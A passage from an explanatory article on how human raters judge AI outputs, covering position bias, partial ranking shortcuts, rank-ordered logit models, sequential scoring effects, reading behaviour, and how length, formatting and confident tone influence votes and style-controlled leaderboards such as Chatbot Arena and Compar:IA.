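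Like survey respondents, paid raters often have to rank every item and have no personal interest in the result. But they may have passed a screening test, and a supervisor may check their work. Neither rate applies directly to AI labelling.

### People comparing two AI outputs

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether order affects people's choices. They recruited 75 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 15 pairs of AI answers to one question and saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. The worker opened answer A, then answer B, and chose the one that was more coherent and closer to a reference answer. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the worker chose the same position both times. The workers' bias rate was 20%, compared with about 25% for random choice.

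This doesn't show that people were free of position effects. The 20% counts only the more common direction, first or last. Someone who guessed on 80% of pairs and judged the rest carefully would have no bias towards either position, but would choose the first position twice on 20% of all pairs and the last position twice on another 20%. Someone who judged 80% of pairs carefully and took the first answer on the rest would have a clear bias, but would get the same 20% figure. Workers also saw both versions of a pair within the same set of 30, so some may have remembered their earlier choice.

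People were more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation of AI models. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. These raters did not have to pick a winner, and when both answers contained invented content, they picked one in only 53% of cases. Koo and colleagues made their workers choose, so some of the reversals in their experiment may have come from workers breaking ties.

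Raters for an Nvidia preference dataset leaned the other way, towards the second response. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, as one would expect if position mattered mainly when the two responses were nearly tied.

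But stronger models may have written more of the second responses, as Wang and colleagues point out, so position may not explain the preference for them. In separate helpfulness scores, raters also scored the second response higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. That fits a real difference in quality, but raters saw both responses while scoring, so position could have affected the scores too. AI judges can have much larger position effects. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), one chose the first image 44.8% of the time, against an expected 27.8%.

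Programmers using an AI coding tool have an extra reason to accept the first suggestion, because they want to get on with their work. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected votes from an extension that shows two code completions, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. The researchers randomized which model's completion went on top. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared. They take this as a sign that users considered both, but 7 seconds is also long enough to read one short completion and accept it.

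*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) was more cautious with Copilot Arena's data. It kept only votes for the second completion, because users may accept the first without properly looking at the other. This precaution doesn't show how often users do so.

Some people follow the order of a list because they think it is a ranking. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of programmers, participants who looked through a list of AI suggestions believed that the tool had put the closest match at the top. A rater who assumes this will take the order as a guide to quality even when the list has been shuffled.

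### Longer lists of answers

The number of items seems to affect which positions people favour. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick the best of several human-written answers to questions about English. Of these workers, 270 saw the answers in random order with no vote counts. They favoured the last answer when the screen showed two, but those near the top when it showed eight. They had no reason to think anyone had sorted the answers, so trust in the order is an unlikely explanation. They also moved the mouse over answers in all positions about equally often, so they don't seem to have stopped before the end of the list.

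The same researchers studied real votes using a change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that they listed them in random order. For Stack Overflow, the programming site, Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it, looking at cases where two answers had the same score.

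The older of the two answers was up to 30% more likely to win the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random, and the effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one won about 45% of the time when listed first and about 35% under random order. That implies it won roughly 25% of the time when listed second, so moving up one place nearly doubled its chances. The votes come from different periods on a fast-growing site, so other changes may have contributed. An earlier analysis by other researchers, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant position effect.

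Both results come from tasks where people chose one human-written answer instead of ranking them all. They also don't show that people generally favour whatever comes first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with shuffled options picked the first option 20.9% of the time, less than the 25% expected if they chose evenly among four options. Those questions had correct answers, though, so people who knew the answer didn't need to use position as a tie-breaker.

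Dery (2022), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, found no order effect among 244 university students who graded 8 to 12 class presentations each. Students gave each project one of five grades right after its presentation. When a student gave two projects the same grade, the software prompted them to choose the better one. Early presentations did not get noticeably more top grades than later ones, and students did not consistently favour the earlier or later project when they broke ties.

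The study is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Everyone in a session saw the presentations in the same order, so a project's quality could hide the effect of its position. Dery also removed 31 students who did not enter their grades in presentation order, because their answers might have been arbitrary. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it may have removed some of the people most likely to take shortcuts. The students also knew the content because they had just watched the presentations live, whereas someone ranking AI outputs can submit a list without reading any of it.

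None of these experiments measured how often people leave a list of three or more AI outputs in its default order. Koo and colleagues did collect suitable rankings. Six workers dragged 13 AI answers into order for each of 50 questions, spending an average of 5.8 minutes on each list. But they tested for order bias only in the separate experiment with pairs. Thirteen answers can be ordered in more than six billion ways, far too many for the uniformity test. If the lists start in random order, a simpler check is to average the final rank of the answer that started at the top. This average should be 7 if the starting order has no effect, and a clearly better average would mean that the starting order had influenced the rankings.

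## Comparing only some of the outputs in a long list

Koo and colleagues' lists each had 13 answers, which make 78 pairs. Their workers took 5.8 minutes per list on average, so comparing every pair would have left about 4.5 seconds for each, including reading time. A rater can rank a list properly without comparing every pair, but skipping becomes a shortcut when the rater orders the skipped pairs by guessing or by keeping the order on the screen.

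### How many comparisons a ranking needs

If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. A rater whose judgments always follow this rule has transitive preferences and can infer some comparisons from others.

The careful rater from the previous section, whose order is B, D, A, C, compares A with B and puts B on top. C loses to A, so it goes to the bottom. D beats A but loses to B, so it goes between them. The ranking is complete after four comparisons. The rater never compared C with B or D, but ranked it below both because it lost to A, and both B and D beat A.

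Ranking four answers sometimes takes five pairwise comparisons. Each comparison has two possible results, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 orders, but four answers have 24 possible orders. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, more than 18 comparisons can distinguish, but 19 are always enough if the rater chooses them well.

Suppose a hurried rater has the same preferences and sees the answers in the order A, B, C, D. The rater picks B as best and C as worst, and leaves A and D in their original order. The result is B, A, D, C. Five of the six pairs match the rater's preferences, but A is above D only because it appeared first.

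With four answers, this costs little. With nine, most of the pairs come from the part of the list that the rater ignored:

| Answers | Pairs | Comparisons that are always enough | Pairs that include the best or worst answer | Pairs within the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 19 | 15 | 21 |

If a rater orders the middle seven of nine answers at random, about half of the 21 pairs among those seven will be in the wrong order. OpenAI's loss formula gives every pair from a prompt the same weight, so the 21 guesses will together outweigh the 15 pairs the rater actually judged. A rater on InstructGPT could have avoided this by marking the seven answers as tied, because OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training.

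Skipping pairs has risks for careful raters too. Someone who weighs accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits all three preferences, and a rater who never compares C with A won't notice the problem. Mistakes also go uncorrected when no comparison is repeated. If a rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's raters, five comparisons will all be right only 42% of the time. Most mistakes probably involve answers of similar quality, where the wrong order does less harm.

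### OpenAssistant's ranking task

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build a public dataset for training chatbots, warned its raters against judging only the extremes. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,000 people contributed. Volunteers wrote most of the assistant's replies, so the task mainly shows how people rank human-written text. The work was otherwise much like ranking AI outputs. A volunteer saw a conversation with two or more possible replies and dragged the replies into order.

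The project's guidelines told volunteers to read every reply, put accuracy and helpfulness first, and not rank by length. LAION, the organisation responsible for the project's website, also published a help page for the task, *Ranking assistant replies*, which said to compare each reply and not "just sort the best and worst". The screen cut off long replies, and volunteers had to click three dots to see the rest. Those who didn't click judged a long reply only by its opening and could miss an error further down.

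The instructions suggest that the organisers expected some people to take these shortcuts, but neither source measures how many did. In a survey of 270 contributors, about 41% agreed that the tasks were repetitive, although 62% found them enjoyable and engaging.

Sorting only the best and worst replies leaves others unordered only when a list has at least four, because in a list of three the remaining reply must be in the middle. OpenAssistant changed its settings during the project, and the last published ones allowed at most two replies to a message. The warning against this shortcut would therefore have mattered only for lists of four or more collected under other settings.

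### Merging several people's rankings

OpenAssistant asked several volunteers to rank the same replies, three in the last published settings, and then merged their rankings. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many people ranked each one above the other.
2. Sort the winning preferences from strongest to weakest.
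3. Accept them in that order, but skip any preference that would create a cycle with those already accepted.
4. Read the final ranking from the accepted preferences.

Kilcher and colleagues give an example with three replies. Two people rank them A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by 3 to 0, and A beats B by 2 to 1. These preferences don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

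The third step matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three people rank the outputs A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B and B beats C, each by 5 to 2, but C beats A by 4 to 3. The method accepts the two larger majorities and skips the smallest, so the result is again A, B, C.

Merging rankings can correct one person's guess, but not a guess that most people share. Suppose one careful rater ranks four replies B, D, A, C, while two hurried raters with the same preferences judge only the best and worst. If all three see the replies in the order A, B, C, D, both hurried raters leave A above D and outvote the careful one. If the software shuffles the list separately for each person, both hurried raters leave A above D only one time in four.

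The merged ranking also doesn't show how close the votes were. OpenAssistant split it into pairs to train a reward model, as OpenAI did, so a 2 to 1 preference and a unanimous one became the same kind of training example.

### Are the lower places less reliable?

Raters may rank the lower items less well even when they try to rank the whole list. The evidence comes mainly from economists and market researchers, who ask people to rank things such as products. They often use the rank-ordered logit model, a form of the Plackett-Luce model that calculates each item's score from its features, such as price.

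Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters from people's first choices alone, or add their second choices, third choices and so on. If the model is right, adding lower choices should make the estimates more precise without changing them much. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the estimates often changed as lower choices were added, and suggested using only the first few. For nine AI answers, using only the top two choices would keep 15 of the 36 pairs.

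Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrank steadily towards zero. This is what one would expect if people's choices became more random further down the list. They proposed a model that lets the amount of error vary by place. In the notation used earlier, a simple version is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_k r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r(y_j)}}.$$

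The new term, $\lambda_k$, measures how strongly the scores influence the choice for place $k$. It is 1 for first place. If it falls to 0.5 for second place, the typical error there is twice as large as for first place. At 0, the rater chooses at random.

In the earlier example with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 0.60 and the order A, B, C has probability 0.45. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, B beats C with probability 0.63 instead of 0.75, and the probability of the full order falls to 0.38. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, it is 0.30.

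This model doesn't describe a rater who picks only the best and worst answers, because if $\lambda_k$ is 0 from second place down, the worst answer is as likely to come second as last. A better model would have that rater choose the best answer, then the worst, and then order the middle with much more error.

People may also differ in how far down a list they can rank. In *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) therefore group people by how many places they can rank, and treat the rest of each list as random. The model estimates who belongs to which group from the rankings. Someone who can identify only the best of three answers would produce the order A, B, C with probability 0.30, which is the 0.60 probability of putting A first times the 0.5 probability of then putting B before C.

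Fok and colleagues found that using complete rankings can seriously bias the results when some people can't rank the whole list. Their model avoids that bias, and it gives more precise estimates than first choices alone if at least some people can rank more than one item. For AI labelling, this would mean keeping the lower ranks from raters who can judge them, instead of cutting every list at the same point.

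The estimates may shrink for a different reason, however. In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) calculated what would happen in a very large survey if people's random errors did not follow the Gumbel distribution that the model assumes. They showed that the estimates can then shrink even when everyone ranks consistently.

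In one example with uniformly distributed errors, the true scores of three items are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. First choices alone give estimates of 2.21 and 1.27 for the top two, with the third fixed at 0. Complete rankings give 1.85 and 0.88, which are 17% and 31% lower, although nobody ranked the lower places less carefully. Normally distributed errors produce a similar pattern.

On their own, shrinking estimates are therefore weak evidence of carelessness. A more direct test would have the same people rank the same AI answers again, presented in a new order, and check whether the lower or middle places change more than the top.

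### How earlier answers affect later ones

Raters usually read a list one answer at a time, so they judge the early answers before they know how good the others are. The clearest evidence comes from search engine experiments in which people called assessors judge how relevant documents are to a query. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reviews several of these experiments.

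In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry gave assessors 15 document descriptions, sorted from most to least relevant or the reverse. The assessors avoided very high and very low scores for the early documents, perhaps to save those scores for later documents. Huang and Wang ran a similar experiment in 2004 with between 5 and 75 documents. They found no order effects with 5 or 75, and suspected that the assessors with 75 were too tired to judge carefully. InstructGPT's lists were at the short end of this range.

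Sakai and colleagues argue that the fine scale was probably the main reason assessors held back, because it's hard to give a 7 or a 1 before seeing the other documents. Both experiments used 7-point scales, as did InstructGPT's scoring screen. Sakai and colleagues' own study was much larger, used three levels of relevance, and let assessors go back and change their labels. Half of the assessments used lists in random order, and half used lists that put documents favoured by many search systems first. The order made little practical difference to the time spent on each document or to agreement between assessors, but assessors with the sorted lists tended to favour the documents that many systems had ranked highly.

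Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, model someone who scores items one by one and can't change earlier scores. In the simplest version, without random error, the item in position $t$ gets the score

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1},$$

where $r_t$ is its rank among the items seen so far, counting from the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 2/3 if it is better than the first and 1/3 if it is worse.

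Suppose a rater sees five items in the order worst, third best, second best, best, fourth best. Their scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3. The last item is better than the first but scores lower because the rater saw three better items in between. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, these scores give the smallest average squared error in estimating where each item stands in the full list. Even a careful rater can therefore score two items in the wrong order.

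They tested these ideas by asking online workers to judge the sizes of circles shown one at a time. In an experiment with 240 workers and five circles, scores for different circles were closer together at the start than at the end. In another, 50 workers judged ten circles, always ending with the five largest. Workers who had seen small circles first gave those five an average score of 8.99 out of 10, while workers who had already seen the same five gave them 6.78.

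A third experiment showed 50 workers the order from the example, with the smallest circle first and the second smallest last. Forty of them scored the two in the wrong order or did not separate them correctly. At the end, 25 of the 50 remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored the pair wrongly. When the researchers swapped the two circles for another 50 workers, 49 scored them correctly.

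Position can also help correct the scores. In the five-item example, multiplying each score by one more than its position gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, which is each item's rank among those scored so far. Inserting the items one by one at these ranks recovers the true order. Real scores contain random error, so Wang and Pananjady developed an algorithm that looks for the best-fitting order. It often did better than sorting by the original scores, both in simulations and on the circle data.

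A screen that shows all the answers together removes much of this problem, because the rater can look back and move an early answer. InstructGPT's raters ranked the answers after scoring them, which gave them a chance to correct their scores. But that helps only if they reread the answers or remember them well. Even with only five circles to remember, half of one group misremembered which of two circles was larger.

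### How much of each answer raters read

Recordings of people's eye and mouse movements show how much they read and whether they go back. The available studies cover one or two answers at a time, not long lists.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recruited 300 people to choose the more helpful of two AI responses. Each person judged 10 pairs. The screen blurred all the text except where the person placed the mouse, which let the researchers record what they read. The dataset covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people.

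Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. This may be efficient, since a serious error near the start can be enough to rule out a response, but it is a problem if the skipped text would have changed the decision.

In 54% of trials, raters returned to the prompt or to one of the responses. They reread their chosen response more often (38% of trials) than the rejected one (25%), perhaps to check their decision. Only about 18% went back and forth between the two responses. Ranking nine answers carefully would usually require far more movement between texts.

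Skipping more words did not noticeably reduce agreement. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss a mistake in it. The blurred screen also slowed people down, which may have made them skip more than usual.

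Eye tracking can record how people read without blurring the text. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of OpenAssistant replies, one after the other, and chose between them. The replies averaged 58 words, and readers' eyes did not stop on about 51% of the words. Skilled readers often skip short or predictable words, so this doesn't mean they ignored half of the content.

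Readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected replies, based on preferences recorded in the original OpenAssistant dataset rather than the readers' own choices. Weaker text might take more effort to read, but the preferred replies were also longer, so differences in length or wording could explain the result.

People seem to read longer answers less evenly. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse tracking to follow 59 people as they questioned AI models about topics they had chosen. People soon reached the end of short answers and went back over the text, but they spent more of their time on the early part of long ones. Some barely read the answers, even though the researchers had already removed 24 other workers, mainly for weak or vague summaries of their conversations. Webcams are too imprecise to show reliably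 which words someone read, but they can show whether a person got past the opening.

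## Judging by length, formatting and confident tone

A rater who reads only the opening of a long answer can still tell how long it is, whether it has headings and bold text, and how confident it sounds. Raters may use these surface cues as signs of quality.

Raters often prefer longer, better formatted or more confident answers, but this alone doesn't show that they are taking a shortcut. A longer answer may include a step that the shorter one leaves out. Headings can make instructions easier to follow, and a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is correct. Better evidence comes from changing the length, formatting or tone while keeping the content the same, to see whether raters change their choice. It would also suggest a shortcut if raters missed errors in confident answers that they caught in hesitant ones, or if they stopped preferring the longer answer once they had read both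 carefully.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, separates length from completeness with two sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer is padded with elaboration that adds no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer is the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, which leaves it incomplete. A judge who goes by length picks the longer answer in both sets, while one who goes by content reliably picks it only in the second. Of the five AI judges, Claude came closest to judging by content, choosing the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time and slightly favouring the original answers over the padded ones. Researchers could use the same pairs to test people.

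### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early test of whether tone affects the errors that raters notice. The researchers asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and also collected answers without these instructions. Online workers checked 1,500 answers for seven types of error, and other workers scored the answers' overall quality, assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

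The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing an error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent with the prompt, workers | Inconsistent with the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
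| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. Complex language did not have this effect. Workers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

However, the instructions changed more than the answers' tone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures come from small samples, too. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that those answers contained more.

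The workers had little time to check facts. Their instructions were to look them up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies a little under three minutes per pair. With seven types of error to check in each of two answers, that leaves about 12 seconds per check, including reading time. Someone working at that speed has good reason to judge accuracy by tone instead of searching.

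Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive. Quality scores also rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Raters may have used length as a shortcut, or they may have wanted complete answers and disliked repetition.

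In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an error checklist changes overall scores. One group filled in the checklist and then scored each answer, while another group gave only a score. For almost every type of error, the checklist group's scores were more strongly correlated with the errors. The researchers conclude that the checklist influenced the scores. But the checklist group had marked those errors itself, and people's scores usually match their own error marks better than someone else's, so part of the difference would probably appear anyway. The average scores of the four models and the human-written reference answers moved by at most 0.13 points, but the five averages were so close together that the reference answers fell from third place to last.

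Votes on public sites also seem to depend little on small errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena and used the AI model GPT-4-Turbo to label 29 properties of each answer. With the other properties equal, an answer with fewer severe errors won an estimated 63% of votes, compared with 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor ones, where 50% means no preference. Voters may have noticed the minor errors and decided they didn't matter, so this is weaker evidence that people miss errors than a test in which they have to look for them. Voters also disliked answers that admitted their limits.

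### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the content more tightly. They asked 800 Mechanical Turk workers to each read one AI-written explanation of whether something described in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. They then varied the tone by swapping a few words, using "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one.

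Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures appear to include correct explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations with an omission, which suggests workers also missed more real errors.

The confident tone did not increase workers' agreement with the AI's verdict or their trust in the AI. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.85 for neutral wording and 3.78 for confident wording, and average trust was 2.70 for both. If tone affects rankings, it may do so indirectly, by making people less likely to notice an error and mark the answer down for it. Workers who caught a planted error gave the AI an average trust score of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Each worker saw only one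 explanation, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often tone would change a ranking.

How confident a text sounds depends on both its hedges, such as "might", and its boosters, words that add emphasis or certainty. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific papers to sound more or less confident, then varied hedges and boosters separately to see how AI reviewers scored them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers, while removing boosters significantly changed only one reviewer's scores. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores, so the AI reviewers did not simply reward confident words.

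People may respond differently. In Park and colleagues' experiment, changing the wording from neutral to confident reduced error reports by 6.5 percentage points, while changing it from hedged to neutral reduced them by 3.4. But those differences are uncertain, and noticing errors is a different task from scoring a paper.

Raters can also draw different conclusions from the same style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. Raters tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting. They split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly favouring the model's versions. Averaging such ratings could make style appear to make no difference even when it matters to most raters. Clearer writing also benefits the reader,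 so preferring it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### How style control works

A public voting site can't produce a plain version of every answer, so some sites adjust their rankings statistically. LMSYS, the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this method, called style control, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)$$

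Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two models' scores, $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the votes follow that difference. Fitting estimates $\gamma$ and all the scores together. If longer answers tend to win, $\gamma$ is positive, and the models that usually write them get lower scores than they would without the length term.

LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. It divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The result is 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. LMSYS then rescales these values to make them comparable with other features.

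Suppose models A and B are compared 1,000 times. A's answer is longer in 800 comparisons and shorter in 200, always by the same relative amount, so $z$ is either 1 or −1. A wins 62% of the votes when its answer is longer and 38% when it is shorter, for a total of 496 + 76 = 572 votes, or 57.2%. This gives A a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale. But B also wins 62% of the votes when its answer is longer. Equal scores and a $\gamma$ of 0.49 fit these results exactly, since σ(0.49) is 62%, so A's adjusted lead is zero.

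LMSYS added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. At that size, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation would get about 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

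The coefficients depend on which other features are in the formula. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

### Votes on Compar:IA

The most detailed recent analysis covers French-language votes on Compar:IA, a public voting site run by the French government that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes that had a winner and ranked 116 models. They reconstructed the text each person could see when voting, so later parts of a conversation did not affect the measurements.

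The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates control for the strength of the models.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
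| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

An 11% increase in the odds would raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 52.6%. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers often have headers, lists and bold text together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes effects of the others. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some language measures were missing. That doesn't explain the fall in the estimate for bold text, which was 20.4% in the smaller set before the researchers added length and language.

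In the full analysis, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds and more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so the measure hardly depends on answer length. Vocabulary variety and bold text had the most stable associations with votes, while readability added little. With formatting alone, the formula matched 63.5% of the votes, and adding length and language raised that only slightly, to 64.2%.

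Vocabulary variety is hard to judge without reading at least some of the text, so it is a less obvious shortcut than bold text. It may also reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms make the vocabulary more varied.

Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Voters may have wanted a complete answer and stopped caring about length once they had one, but a difference in length is also easier to see between two short answers.

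Much of the association between style and votes comes from differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues ignored which model had written each answer, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, vocabulary variety with 32.3% and longer sentences with 23.7%. Giving each model its own score reduced these figures to 11.0%, 16.8% and 2.3%. Models that wrote long sentences therefore won more votes, but sentence length had almost no association with votes once the model was accounted for. Even the smaller figures don't show how adding bold text to an existing answer would affect votes, because answers from one model also differ in accuracy, completeness and the questions they address.

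The researchers also compared votes after one question with votes after several. In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single question and only 3.1% after a longer conversation. The association for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. One would expect this pattern if people relied on formatting only until they had read more. But people choose whether to continue, and someone who asks three questions may still skim every answer.

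Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On 27 July 2026, switching on the live site's own version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

### What the adjustment removes and what it leaves in

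Style control corrects an error if people vote for length or formatting by mistake. But suppose that in the example with 1,000 comparisons, the longer answers won because they included a step the shorter ones left out. The votes would be the same, so the formula would again reduce A's lead to zero, even though A gave the better answer more often. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that on a reasoning question, working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

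People may also value a style for itself. If the ranking is meant to predict which model they will enjoy using, removing the effect of clear formatting makes it less accurate. If it is meant to show which model is most often correct, the adjustment may help, but only if the estimated effect of style doesn't include differences in correctness. Models can also learn to write longer answers from people's votes, which gives developers another reason to discourage voting for length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests this may be why one model's answers became longer.

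Loading time is the clearest example of how adjusting rankings can remove real differences in quality. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Slower answers also did better. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that there could be another explanation. In the same data, versions of Claude that spent extra time reasoning did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time could therefore penalise a model for work that improved its answers.

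Tone can also be part of what the user asked for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone, and reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had typed requests such as "Roast me", for which a harsh tone showed that the model had followed the instruction.

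A single coefficient can't account for such differences between tasks. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests, although the researchers sorted the requests with a simple, unvalidated keyword method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

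The adjustment can also leave some effects of style in the ranking. If one model always sounded confident and its rivals never did, no one could tell from the votes whether it won because of its tone or its content. Adding a term for tone would not solve this, because many combinations of scores and coefficients would fit the data equally well.

Real models vary more than this, but they have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers replaced the words of each response with "xxx" and kept only the formatting. A classifier could still identify the chat model about 73% of the time. On Compar:IA, giving each model its own score reduced the association for bold text by about 60% on the formula's logarithmic scale. The adjusted ranking leaves that share of the association in the models' scores, whether it comes from better answers or from voters liking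 those models' style.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brings the ranking closer to measures of ability that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the original ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlations with six other benchmarks. All these differences could be due to chance, and the comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the live site. The results therefore give no sign that adjustment makes the ranking a better measure of ability, though it could still help for particular models.

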